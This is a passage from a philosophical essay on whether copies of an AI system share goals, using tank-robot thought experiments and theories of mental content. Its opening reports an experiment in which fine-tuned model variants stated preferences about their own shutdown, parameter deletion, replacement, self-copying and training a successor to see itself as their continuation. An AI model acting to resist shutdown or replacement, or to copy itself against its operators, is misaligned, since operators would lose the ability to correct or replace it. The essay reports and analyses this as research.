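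They then told each model about another deployment with the same parameters, memories, context, objective, preferences and tools, running in a separate environment, and asked whether the two were the same individual. In another scenario, the operator asked the model to approve a plan to shut it down, delete its parameters and give its work to a substitute. The substitute was either the identical deployment or an unrelated one that differed in all six respects. The table gives averages over the five models.

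| What the model learned that "I" refers to | Says the identical deployment is itself | Approves an identical substitute | Approves an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights: anything with the same parameters | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Family: the whole line of related models | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal: any system pursuing the same objective | 80% | 95% | 52% |
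| Preference: anything with the same preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Instance: only this running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Many of these variants answered that both deployments belonged to one lineage. Hao and Ho counted that answer as a "no", which lowered the family figure.

Models trained to identify with something that can exist in many places at once were usually willing to be replaced by a copy, but much less willing to be replaced by an unrelated AI. The instance variants, trained to identify with a single running process, rejected both replacements because that process would end either way. The weights variants, trained to identify with their parameters, refused proposals to delete every copy of those parameters 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. They agreed to be shut down about three times in four when the parameters would survive elsewhere.

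Hao and Ho also asked for approval to make a complete copy of the model, though the copy would bring no practical benefit. The original models approved 15% of the time and the instance variants 24%, while the other four variants averaged between 42% and 53%. Gemma, one of the five models, showed the opposite pattern, with the original approving 69% of the time and its trained variants only 3% to 12%. In a scenario about configuring a successor, the original models nearly always had it take instructions from the operator, but the family, goal and preference variants chose to train it to see itself as their continuation 43% to 48% of the time.

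All of these results are stated preferences. The models chose between fixed options in hypothetical scenarios, with no chance to act, and another language model classified their answers. Hao and Ho trained each variant with only one random seed, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between training runs. Some averages also rest on few answers. One original model declined to answer most of the substitution questions, and its 0% approval of an identical substitute comes from just 20 responses.

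The experiment doesn't show whether copies share goals, because shared goals were part of the scenario. The models read that the other deployment had "the same standing objective", and the question was only whether it was the same individual. The quoted phrase is also ambiguous, because two deployments with the objective "keep my tank full" could share its exact wording and still need different tanks to be full.

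An AI can recognise a copy as itself without sharing its goal, and vice versa. The instance variants were told that the other deployment had the same objective, but they never described it as themselves. Two firefighters can likewise want the same fire out without being the same person. Conversely, each tank robot could recognise the other as itself and still achieve its own goal better with 80 litres than with 50. Recognition would remove the conflict only if it also led each robot to count both tanks as "my tank". Hao and Ho never made the deployments compete, so their results don't show whether recognition has this effect.

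### Taking "my" out of the goal

Restating a goal without "I", "my" and "here" shows how much of a difference between two copies is due to self-reference. "Keep my tank full of water" becomes "keep copy X's tank full of water", where X is whichever copy has the goal. If this sentence fits both copies and only the value of X differs, self-reference explains the whole difference. Filling in X shows whether the goals conflict. "A's tank is full" and "B's tank is full" cannot both come true with 100 litres in the reservoir, but they can with 200.

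Some indexicals are easy to miss. "Help the user" has no "my" in it, but it usually means the user in this conversation. If a buyer and a seller each ask a copy of one chatbot to negotiate for them, the copies have the same instruction but opposing aims. Similarly, "Keep every tank full" may mean every tank at this site, and then the copies at A and B would still compete for the reservoir.

The restatement also shows when something other than self-reference is involved. In the original case, where each site has a different liquid, "keep copy X's tank full of water" fits the robot at A. For the robot at B, replacing X with B settles which tank the goal is about, but we still don't know whether the goal is to fill it with water or with the liquid in B's pipe.

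## Judging by internal state

If internal state alone determines what a goal is about, two tank robots in the same state have the same goal. An internalist can therefore say whether the robots share a goal without finding out what is in either pipe.

Some internalists stop there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them extreme internalists and describes an argument from one of them, Gabriel Segal. Ghost hunters act on their concept of a ghost, which helps explain what they do even though ghosts don't exist. If that concept can explain behaviour without depending on a real kind, perhaps the concept of water can too. Moderate internalists accept Putnam's and Burge's examples, so they can grant that the robots have different wide goals. But they hold that the robots also share a narrow goal, and they need to say what it is.

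### The same function at both sites

In the 1980s, the philosophers Stephen White and Jerry Fodor proposed treating narrow content as a function in the mathematical sense, a rule that takes an input and returns one output. For a goal, the input is a situation and the output is a satisfaction condition. Self-referring goals already work like this, since "keep my tank full" returns a condition on A's tank for one copy and on B's tank for the other. Ignoring the question of whose tank it is, and writing *f* for the robots' narrow goal:

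*f*(site A) = the tank is full of water

*f*(site B) = the tank is full of the other liquid

The two outputs are the robots' wide goals, and they differ. The function is the same, because it depends only on internal state.

The output of *f* depends on what we include in the situation. If someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would still be thinking about water the next morning, so the Stanford Encyclopedia includes both where a thinker acquired a concept and where he is now. The weights of both tank robots come from site A, so an externalist who goes by training would say that *f* returns "full of water" for both. Including training in the situation changes the outputs of *f* but not *f* itself, so internalists can give their verdict before externalists agree on what fixes wide content.

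But it is odd to call a function a goal. Suppose a tanker driver mistakenly fills the tank at site B with water. Someone who knows *f* and what is in the tank still can't say whether the robot's goal has been met, because *f* determines a goal only once the site is specified. Fodor noticed the same problem with thoughts. On this account, a thought's narrow content doesn't determine when the thought is true.

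One remedy uses an idea that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker introduced for another purpose. We take the condition that *f* returns in a situation and check whether that same situation meets it. The table shows this check for three situations, the last being site A after a delivery of antifreeze.

| Condition that *f* returns | 1. Site A, tank full of water | 2. Site B, tank full of the other liquid | 3. Site A, tank full of antifreeze |
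|---|---|---|---|
| In situation 1: full of water | **met** | not met | not met |
| In situation 2: full of the other liquid | not met | **met** | not met |
| In situation 3: full of water | met | not met | **not met** |

The bold entries on the diagonal are "met", "met" and "not met". Together they make up a separate satisfaction condition, roughly that the tank is full of whatever liquid the site normally supplies. Both robots have this condition, and it can go unmet, so it is a better candidate for a shared goal than the function alone.

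### "The clear liquid around here"

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to build "thought logging" systems, which would use computational facts about an AI, such as its weights, activations and history, to produce a running list of what it believes and wants. The log of a chess program might list the goal of winning, then a judgement that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

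Externalism poses a problem for such a logger because the numbers it reads from the two tank robots are identical. Chalmers suggests three solutions. Researchers could give the logger facts about the environment, so it would print "water" at A and the name of the other liquid at B. He points out that it isn't obvious in advance how to specify those facts, and that sometimes nobody knows them, as nobody in 1750 knew that water is H2O. Researchers could instead restrict the log to narrow content, which would make the two logs the same. Or they could mix the two methods, using environmental facts where they have them and fairly narrow descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". Chalmers thinks this substitution usually loses little explanatory power.

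Judging the tank robots by internal state has no drawback for a technician. The entry "Goal: tank full of the clear liquid around here" is correct at both sites, and the technician can use it to predict what each valve will do. The words "around here" are essential because without them either liquid would satisfy the goal at either site, and the description would no longer pick out water at A and the other liquid at B.

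A critic can object that the description isn't narrow, because words like "liquid" may themselves have wide content. At a site C, the pipe might carry a powder so fine that it flows, looks clear to the camera and holds up the float. A robot there could be in the same internal state as the other two, yet it would be wrong to say that its goal concerned a liquid. We could instead say "the stuff around here that holds up the float", but the critic could then raise the same objection to "float". There may not be enough purely narrow words to describe the goal.

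I don't think the description has to be completely narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that narrowness can be a matter of degree, or relative to a chosen range of environments. "The clear liquid around here" fits the robots at A and B equally well and fails only somewhere as strange as C, so it is narrow enough if we want to compare A and B.

### Fodor's argument from behaviour

So far we have a way to define a shared goal, but no strong reason to care about it. Fodor gave the best-known reason in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (Egan 1991) sets out his argument that scientists classify things by their causal powers, and that two things have the same causal powers if they would have the same effects in every setting that the laws of nature allow. Psychologists should therefore put twins' mental states in the same class.

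The comparison has to hold the setting fixed. An astronaut on the Moon can lift a weight that someone on Earth can't, but this doesn't make the astronaut stronger. Likewise, the robot at A fills a tank with water and the robot at B doesn't, but if we swapped them, each would do what the other had been doing, so on Fodor's test they have the same causal powers.

Fodor also tried to show that it would be silly to classify things by facts external to them. He called every particle in the universe an H-particle when his dime lay heads up and a T-particle when it lay tails up. Turning the dime over would then convert every particle from one kind to the other, but a physicist would be mad to take any notice. He thought a psychologist who distinguished twins' mental states by the chemistry of their surroundings would be making the same mistake.

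One objection is that the robots behave differently, since one puts water in a tank and the other puts in something else. Fodor replied that if this counted as different behaviour, it would follow that the twins' brains were in different states, which is absurd. Egan shows that it wouldn't follow. She imagines a company that sells two physically identical answering machines, one to a single person and one to the Isle of View Hotel. Both produce the same sounds, but callers to the first hear "I love you" and callers to the second hear the hotel's name. A linguist would count these as two messages, but nobody would conclude that the machines differ inside.

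But Egan doesn't think the objection succeeds either. Even if the twins behave differently, someone would need a further argument to show that different mental states explain this better than different surroundings do. I can't see what that argument would be for the tank robots. The tank at B contains the other liquid because B's pipe carries it. If somebody swapped the supplies, the contents of the tanks would change too, with no change to either robot.

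### Burge on the role of the environment

Burge had argued in 1986, a year before Fodor's book, that psychologists already classify mental states partly by their relations to the environment. His main example was the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of vision, which explains how the visual system works out the shapes of things from patterns of light. The calculation succeeds only because the world has certain regularities. Suppose a state of the visual system normally occurs when someone looks at a shadow, but in a world with different optics it normally occurs when someone looks at a crack. On Burge's reading, Marr's theory would count the state as representing shadows in one world and cracks in the other.

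This reading is contested. According to *Content, Computation and Externalism*, most philosophers think that computational theories classify states only by their form, not by what they represent. An engineer tracing a fault in the tank robots would work that way.

An example Burge gave in 1989 suits the robots better. In it, an organ is just like a heart, but its function is to pump waste. A surgeon could swap it with a real heart, and each would do the other's job well. A biologist could still reasonably treat them as two kinds of organ, because we usually judge what an organ can do relative to its normal environment.

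In 1991 Fodor conceded that some relations to the outside world affect causal powers. One example is being a planet, which requires orbiting a star. He then tried to find a rule that would include properties like this but exclude wide content. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argues that he failed, because his reasoning either doesn't exclude wide content or excludes every relational property. By the mid-1990s Fodor had given up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology.

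Burge's heart example shows that a science can classify identical mechanisms differently because of their surroundings, so Fodor's general premise about science looks false. But the example doesn't yet show that the two tank robots have different goals. The heart and the waste pump have different normal environments, whereas both robots run weights trained at site A. If site A is the normal environment for those weights, the robot at site B is like a heart that a surgeon has put in the waste pump's place, which still has the function of a heart. The robot at B has a different goal from the robot at A only if installing it at B gave it a new normal environment.

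Fodor's argument still supports a more modest conclusion. Someone who wants to predict when the valves will open can use *f* for both robots and needs to know nothing else about their goals. This is a good reason to recognise a shared goal, but it doesn't justify denying that the robots also have wide goals, which may differ.

### Is the shared item a goal at all?

The longest attack on narrow content is *Narrow content*, a 2018 book by the philosophers Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, who call the hope that it can explain action or anything else "forlorn". They don't deny that narrow content exists. In a summary of the book, *Précis of narrow content* (2020), they observe that assigning the same content to every thought trivially makes that content narrow. We could do the same with goals by assigning one goal to every machine. The tank robots would then share a goal, but they would also share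 it with every dishwasher. For a narrow goal to be useful, the goal and the circumstances together should, at a minimum, determine whether the goal has been met.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that narrow content can't do even this much without help that makes it pointless. Their main example is Mirror Man, whose brain has mirror-image halves. He has two matching thoughts at once, each of which he would express as "Kit is human". One is about a person on his left and is true, and the other is about a wax figure on his right and is false. Because the thoughts match internally, they must have the same narrow content. They also belong to the same man in the same world at the same time, so none of these can explain why only one is true.

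A similar problem could arise for a robot that stands between two tanks, where each half of its symmetrical controller has the goal "keep that tank full". The left tank is full and the right one is empty, but the right tank's gauge is stuck at "full", so both halves are in the same state. If *f* takes only the world, the robot and the time as inputs, it has to return the same verdict for both goals, even though only one has been met. We could add an input to specify which goal we mean. But if the inputs can include the goal itself, we could give every goal the same content and let the inputs account for all the differences, as Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne point out for thoughts, which takes us back to goal number 1.

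Some internalists reply that the two halves of Mirror Man's brain are two agents, and Chalmers has suggested that mirror images aren't exact duplicates. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have further examples designed to avoid both replies. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, complains that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne fail to separate indexical thoughts from other thoughts, and that this makes many of their arguments irrelevant. The complaint seems right about the robot between the tanks, since its two goals differ in which tank "that" refers to, not in which liquid they concern.

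Another reply is to count the thinker's identity as internal. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call the resulting content "quasi-narrow", and twins need not share it. An internalist could perhaps accept that for people. But the tank robots are two individuals, so this reply doesn't guarantee that they have the same goal.

I think the best answer for the tank robots is to assign the narrow goal to the whole copy instead of to separate states within it. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have since conceded that some of their criticisms of this approach are not decisive, and that Mirror Man would be no threat to one version of it. Alex Byrne defends the approach against their criticisms but expects it to make matters worse for internalists. In *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content* (2020), he argues that the case against internalists gets stronger in a more traditional framework. But each tank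 robot has one tank and one goal, so once we have specified the world, the copy and the time, there is nothing left to specify.

The function *f* is also not empty in the way that goal number 1 is. Suppose a third robot at site A has learned to keep its tank empty. In the same situation, its function returns a different condition than *f* does, and we would expect the robot to work its valve differently. So *f* sorts machines by how they would act, which is what Fodor wanted narrow content to do.

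It is still unclear which situations *f* should cover. The philosophers Ned Block and Stalnaker ask what we should hold constant when we imagine a mental state in other surroundings. If we hold only the numbers constant, we have to include a machine in which the same numbers control the speed of a train, and the outputs of *f* will have nothing in common. If we also require the numbers to keep their wide meaning, we rule out site B, and if we require them to keep their narrow meaning instead, the definition is circular, because narrow meaning is what we set out to define.

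With the robots, we can hold more than the numbers constant. The system includes the program and the connections to the valve, which rules out the train example. We can then specify which situations we mean, such as any site where a pipe feeds a tank with something the float can float on. I doubt that *f* has definite values outside that range, but both actual sites fall within it. The robot between the two tanks is still a difficulty for this account, because it has two matching goals about different objects.

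### How far out the goal reaches

The robots' goal might concern only the gauge, not the liquid as assumed so far. Petersen asks how far along a chain of causes a goal reaches, starting with a familiar example of a frog that snaps up a tiny metal ball flying past. The frog made a mistake if it was after a fly, but not if it was after any small dark flying thing or a spot on its retina. For the paperclip machine, the candidate goals are paperclips, images of paperclips and, Petersen adds, what its designers intended.

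For the tank robots the choice affects whether there is anything to argue about.

| What the goal concerns | At site A | At site B | Do the copies' goals differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge reading | "Full" | "Full" | No, on any theory |
| The liquid in the tank | Water | The other liquid | Internalists and externalists disagree |
| What people wanted the robot for | For example, drinking water | For example, coolant | It depends on whose intentions count |

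If the robots aim only at a gauge reading, an externalist has no reason to say their goals differ. The reading is part of each robot's internal state, and in a twin case the internal states match. Each robot still aims at a reading on its own gauge, but that difference is due to self-reference again, not to chemistry. The agreement isn't very reassuring, because a robot with this goal would succeed at either site by wedging a brick under the float.

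Petersen leans towards Dennett's view that there may be no definite fact about what the frog was after, and that this isn't a serious problem. If the same is true of a robot with only a float, there is no definite fact about whether its goal could differ from its copy's in the way externalists describe. As with the paperclip machine, richer links to the world make it more plausible that the frog has a goal about things in the world. If people keep throwing the frog metal balls and it moves to a place with more flies, it is more plausibly after flies.

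The corresponding robot would weigh the tank whenever the float reads full, find the brick and remove it. Wanting the float up would no longer explain its behaviour, and it would be reasonable to say that its goal concerns the liquid. But weighing the tank would not distinguish water from another liquid of the same density. The robot's behaviour can therefore be good evidence that its goal concerns the liquid without showing whether the goal is water or whatever comes out of the pipe.

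## Judging by present surroundings, training history or shared language

Each of Putnam's twins still lives with the liquid from which he learned the word "water". An externalist can therefore attribute the difference in meaning between their words either to where the twins are now or to where they learned to talk. These explanations have different implications for the tank robot at site B, which acts on one liquid but has weights trained on another.

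### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, uses a drinks machine to make the same separation. He calls the part that tests coins a "two-bitser", after a slang term for a US quarter. When someone inserts a real quarter, the two-bitser normally goes into an internal state, Q. Some metal slugs also put it into Q, and occasionally a real quarter doesn't. Its owners would call both of these mistakes.

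Someone then takes a two-bitser straight from the American factory and installs it in a drinks machine in Panama. The local quarter-balboa has a different design from a US quarter but the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal. The device goes into state Q for either coin, as it would have in the United States, but what counts as a mistake has changed. Accepting a quarter-balboa is an error only in the United States, where it is a kind of slug, and accepting a US quarter is an error only in Panama. Accepting a metal slug is an error in both countries.

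Dennett attributes the change to the shared intentions of the device's designers, builders, owners and users. If we ignored those intentions, we could describe the device as a detector of quarters, quarter-balboas and slugs, and hardly anything it did would be a mistake.

This makes users' purposes a separate factor from surroundings and training. Suppose the managers of site B bought their robot to keep a tank of coolant full, and the pipe carries coolant. Like the two-bitser in Panama, the robot is doing its job. Now suppose they wanted drinking water, but the supplier connected the coolant pipe by mistake. The robot's internal state, surroundings and training are the same as before, but it is now failing at the job they gave it.

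Dennett doesn't think there is any deeper fact behind such judgements. He imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. Visitors show the tribe some acetylene, and they call it "glug" too. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. Both are natural kinds, and nothing the tribe has said or done favours one over the other. Learning chemistry would force them to choose, but Dennett sees no reason to think there was already an answer. He applies the same reasoning to people, whose design comes from natural selection instead of an engineer, and says that when more than one interpretation is well supported, there is no fact about which is correct.

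The tank robot resembles the tribe. Every tank it filled in training contained water, so "keep the tank full of water" and "keep the tank full of clear liquid" fit its training equally well. Only the second goal is met at site B.

Other externalists think that some relation between a system and its environment does settle the matter. Ludwig (1996), in *Duplicating Thoughts*, sorts their views by imagining "Duped", an exact physical duplicate of himself that comes into existence by chance. Some externalists hold that thoughts depend on a thinker's dispositions and current environment, so Duped would have thoughts, and his surroundings would affect what they were about. Others hold that thoughts depend on past dealings with the world. Duped has no past, so on their view he has no thoughts. A third group emphasises how other people in the thinker's community use their words. They can allow that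 Duped has thoughts, though not all of Ludwig's if he appears in a different community.

### What the copy deals with now

On the simplest causal theories, a mental state is about whatever it regularly causes or is caused by. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the examples that cats tend to cause perceptions of cats and that the desire for ice cream tends to cause someone to eat ice cream. If we treat the robots' goals like the desire for ice cream, the goal at A is about water, because it regularly leads to a tank of water, and the goal at B is about the other liquid. The copies would then have different goals, whatever happened in training.

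But this theory counts too few cases as failures. If somebody secretly connects A's pipe to B's supply, the robot at A starts to produce a tank full of the other liquid. If its goal is whatever it now tends to produce, its goal has changed too, so it can't be failing. We could instead average what it produces over a longer period, such as the past month. The robot would then fail for the first few weeks after the switch and succeed after that. But a month has no obvious advantage over a day or a year, and a longer period makes the theory depend more on the robot's history and less on its present surroundings.

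Causal theorists can allow for error more carefully. The philosopher Dennis Stampe proposed that a state is about what it would correlate with under optimal conditions, meaning conditions in which the mechanism that produces it works well. To apply this to the robot, we would need to know what the robot is for before we could decide which liquid belongs in the optimal conditions. Stampe appealed to biologically normal conditions, which others have explained through evolution, so this version also relies on history.

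Fodor's theory doesn't use history to determine what a thought is about. Zebras cause people to think "zebra", and so do mules painted with stripes. But painted mules have this effect only because zebras do, whereas zebras would have it even if nobody painted mules. Fodor concludes that the thought is about zebras.

This test doesn't distinguish the tank robots' goals. Water and the liquid at site B each lift the float because of their density, so neither effect depends on the other. Neither liquid is therefore a case of mistaken identity like the painted mule, and the state that makes the robot close the valve seems to be about any liquid dense enough to lift the float, which is the same at both sites. To conclude that the copies have different goals, a causal theorist needs a reason to say that each robot's state is about the specific kind of liquid at its site rather than the broader kind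 that includes both.

*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) offers one such reason. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she shouted "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so neither her past nor her present abilities explain why her thought was about cats, and therefore mistaken. But children who make this mistake predictably learn to correct it. On Buckner's theory, her thought was already about cats because learning would make it track cats better.

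If a state currently responds to certain features in an environment, its content is the property that error correction there would likely make it respond to better, if it changes at all. This error correction works by comparing predictions with what happens next. A child who predicts a miaow and hears a roar has evidence of an error, even if nobody tells her the right answer. Changes that reduce such errors tend to last, and in simple animals, states usually settle into responding to natural kinds.

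Two robots that could still learn might therefore have different goals even while their internal states matched. Suppose the sensor readings at A and B will be identical until the first frost, when only the water freezes. From then on, one robot would learn to predict the behaviour of water and the other that of the liquid in its own pipe. On Buckner's theory, this difference in what they would go on to learn can make the contents of their internal states differ before the frost.

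The actual tank robots have fixed weights, which changes the verdict. Buckner denies this kind of content to a frog that keeps snapping at pellets forever, because the frog can't correct the error. A copy that can't learn is in the same position, though it could still have the simpler kinds of content that Buckner allows. Buckner also refuses to assign contents finer than anything the system could ever learn to distinguish. So even with learning switched back on, there would be no reason to give the robots different contents if their sensors could never register any effect of the difference between the liquids.

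### What training selected

Teleosemantic theories explain what a mental state represents by its function. A mammal's heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and reproduced, so only the pumping is its function. Ruth Millikan extended this idea to mental states. Karen Neander applied it to toads, which have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving things. Toads with this state caught more flies, so in her view the state has the function of responding to such things and therefore represents them.

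Functions of this kind make error possible, because they don't change whenever circumstances do. For example, a heart that stops pumping still has the function of pumping.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the role of natural selection. Trainers measure a model's errors with a number called the loss, and weights that reduce it tend to survive further adjustment. They don't think it matters that mutations are random and training adjustments are not, since either process provides a standard for what the result is supposed to do. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* also lists reinforcement learning and deliberate design as sources of functions, alongside natural selection. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food has a capacity whose function is to press the lever, although rats did not evolve to press levers.

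Something can have a function without having a goal, as a heart does. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) explains the difference by comparing AlexNet, which labels images, with DQN, which plays Atari games. In training, AlexNet received the correct label after each guess, and its guesses didn't affect which image came next. DQN received only the score and the next screen, and its moves affected both. To do well, it had to make moves that would raise its score later. Butlin argues that DQN has a goal and AlexNet doesn't, because only DQN's training selected outputs for what they led to.

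DQN's learning rule shows how this works. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s. After each action it calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system has just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. The system then moves its old estimate in the direction of the error.

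Suppose the tank robot learned in this way and received a reward only when the tank was full. It opens the valve on a half-empty tank and gets no reward yet, so R is 0. The new situation, with water flowing in, has an estimated value of 10, γ is 0.9, and the old estimate for opening the valve was 2. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so the estimate for opening the valve goes up. Over many repetitions, these updates pass credit for a full tank back to the actions that lead to one.

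Butlin holds that a system keeps its goals when training stops, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. But if engineers trained a second network the way AlexNet was trained, using DQN's moves as the correct answers, that network would have no goal on his view, even if it played identically. Its training would have taught it which move to make in each situation, regardless of what the moves achieved.

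The copy at site B differs from such an imitation because its weights were trained, even though the machine running them was not. A teleosemantic theory can therefore treat the copy much as it treats an animal's heart, which has a function before its first beat because of what earlier hearts did. Loading the weights file preserves a similar connection between the copy and its training.

Judged by training history, the two freshly deployed robots share a goal. Training at A kept their weights because they led a robot to fill a tank with water. If that makes water the goal, both robots have that goal, and the one at B has been failing since it arrived. Externalism therefore doesn't by itself imply that copies in different environments have different goals. This result also fits the common judgement that Oscar, if moved to Twin Earth overnight, would still mean water by "water" when he woke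 up.

It is less clear what goal the robots share. Every successful episode in training put water in the tank, lifted the float and made the gauge read "full". In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) raises a similar problem about someone who learns to recognise a loon's song. A general-purpose learning mechanism in the brain picks out the pattern, but we can't tell from the mechanism's purpose whether the new state is about loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound.

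One way to narrow the options is to ask which conditions explain the past successes. Shea (2024), in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, gives the example of aggressive red-headed finches, which win nest sites from passive black-headed finches but do badly against other red-heads. Their aggression persists because of the encounters that go well, so the state that triggers it represents a passive rival at a good nest site. The corresponding condition for the robot was that opening the valve let in something that would lift the float. Water met this condition in every successful episode, but a theorist could describe what came in as water or as liquid of a certain density.

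Whichever description is right applies to both copies, because they have the same training history. They therefore share a goal, even if that history leaves it unclear what the goal is.

Separate training runs give a different result. Suppose one robot trains at A with water, another trains at B with the other liquid, and they end up with the same weights. If training made the local liquid the goal in each case, the robots have different goals. They would still have different goals if someone then installed both at site A, where the robot trained on water would succeed and the other would fail. An inspector would need the training records to tell which was which, because the robots themselves would be identical. Anyone who judges by training history has to accept this result, even though it seems implausible.

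Still, identical weights don't prove that two models represent the same things. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which suggests that models are converging on the structure of reality. They had found that as models grow, they become more alike in which inputs they treat as similar. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue against the hypothesis that two models can organise their inputs in the same way without this settling what their internal states are about. (They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that many of the reported similarities disappeared after a correction for chance matches, which become more common in larger models.) Models with identical weights organise their inputs in exactly the same way, but by Landau and Keren's argument this doesn't settle what their internal states are about either.

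### Swampman

The best-known objection to judging by history comes from a story Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, behaves exactly as Davidson would. But he has no evolutionary or personal past, so if the content of thoughts depends on history, he has no thoughts. Davidson accepted this conclusion, but many philosophers see it as a reason to reject historical theories of content.

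For the tank robot, we can replace the lightning with a random number generator that happens to produce the same file of weights. A robot that ran this file would open its valve whenever the level fell, but on a history standard it wouldn't have the goal of keeping the tank full.

Millikan answers that Swampman is irrelevant. Useful scientific categories, which she calls "real kinds", group things that are alike for a reason. People resemble one another because they share ancestors, while Swampman resembles them by coincidence. So he doesn't belong to the kind scientists study when they study people, and our sense that he has thoughts is little evidence about that kind.

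*What really lives in the swamp?* concedes that Swampman can't serve as an example of a system with representations but gives him another use. It compares him to a physics laboratory that suddenly appears in a universe without conscious beings. Nobody thinks such a universe exists, but quantum mechanics would explain the experiments there as well as it does here, so its explanations must not depend on conscious observers. Neuroscientists reason similarly when they disable part of an animal's brain. If the animal performs a task as well as before, that part probably wasn't contributing.

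We can apply this test to the robot with the random file. If a technician explains that the valve opened because the robot aims to keep the tank full and the level had dropped, the explanation works as well for this robot as for the trained ones, without any mention of training history. History is needed, though, to explain why a robot has weights that fill tanks so reliably. The trained robots have them because training kept weights that did so, while the robot with the random file got them by luck.

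Ludwig doubts that we have a clear intuition that Swampman lacks thoughts. He asks readers to suppose that he is a duplicate who came into existence just after somebody else finished the first sentence of his paper. He would then be wrong to believe that anyone had invited him to write it, or that he had a wife, parents and colleagues, but he finds it perfectly conceivable that he would believe these things. The argument is quite strong for people, but it has little force for a valve controller because it depends on imagining being the duplicate.

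Shea's compromise is that Swampman has no representations at first but soon acquires them. He imagines two monkeys that lightning has just created. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reliably reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. He argues that nothing yet makes the first monkey right and the second wrong, because neither movement has done anything for either animal. After a few meals, the first monkey's way of reaching has helped keep it alive, and the food has reinforced that behavior. It now makes sense to call the reaching successful and to explain its success by saying that the monkey represents where the grape is.

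Shea's definition of a "task function" makes this precise. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces the outcome robustly, meaning from a range of starting points and despite disturbances.
- Either producing it in the past helps to explain why the system still produces it, or someone designed the system to produce it.

Past outcomes can provide the explanation through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or by helping the system itself survive. So the robot with the random file could acquire a function by working at a site and learning from the results.

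A trained robot could move from A to B and receive feedback there for years without its weights ever changing. This could happen in two ways.

Learning might be switched on at B even though there are no errors to correct. In the example above, the estimate for opening the valve would stop rising when it reached 9, because 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. If the robot arrives at B with accurate estimates and the tank there behaves like the one at A, every error is zero and the weights stay the same. But they would have changed if the tank had kept running dry, so filling it with the other liquid is now part of the reason the robot still has these weights. Shea therefore has grounds to say that the robot has acquired a new function.

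Learning might instead be switched off, so that the feedback only goes into a log that the robot can't read. The feedback then does nothing to maintain the weights, which would stay the same however badly the robot performed. But it could still affect whether the robot survives. If B's managers scrap robots that let tanks run low, this robot is still there partly because it kept its tank full. That resembles Shea's third route, but he developed that route for organisms that keep themselves alive, and it is unclear whether it covers a machine that survives because its managers are satisfied.

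Even if the robot gains a new function at B, it may keep the old one. Shea allows that functions from different sources can conflict. His example is a rat that learns to press a lever that stimulates its brain's reward centres, and so gains a function that does nothing for its survival. Likewise, the robot at B might have one function from its training and another from its later work, though the first might fade with time.

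### Words with a human history

A robot that takes instructions in English is also connected to water through the people who use the word "water". Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that this kind of connection may be enough for a language model's words to refer to things the model has never encountered.

If ants at a picnic happened to trace out the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they wouldn't have said anything about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. But if a student called Luke texted the same sentence, his message would be about Peano, and it would be false because Kurt Gödel proved this. The name would refer to Peano even if the only sentence Luke had ever read about him made the same mistake, leaving Luke with no useful knowledge of Peano and unable to tell him from Gödel. It would refer to Peano because a chain of use runs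 from Luke through other speakers to Peano himself.

A model that trains on the sentence Luke read seems to be at the end of the same chain. It receives only strings of symbols, but people have used those strings to refer to things, and the model doesn't need to know this history any more than Luke does. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar suggestion about a model's internal states. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes the model's activations, so a long causal path runs from cats to the activations.

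Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled the matter. The chain might give words reference only when the speaker belongs to a community of speakers, and whether a model does is debatable. They think a model is more like Luke than like the ants, because it uses language in ordinary ways. Another objection is that a speaker must intend to refer to something. If that means intending to pick out whatever fits one's beliefs, Luke is a counterexample, since his belief fits Gödel. A weaker requirement, such as intending to use a word as other people do, is more plausible, but a sceptic can doubt that models have even this intention.

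Other philosophers accept the externalist starting point but draw different conclusions. As Mandelkern and Linzen report, Butlin argued in 2021 that chatbots' words can refer but those of plain language models can't. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that AI systems' words do refer, but that the standard externalist theories can't explain how, because of their "crippling anthropocentric biases". The tank robot shows why someone might think so. In the best-known account of naming, Saul Kripke's, somebody gives a thing a name and other people pass it on. Nobody ever named anything with the numbers inside the robot's controller, so if those numbers are about water, a theory modelled on human naming won't explain why.

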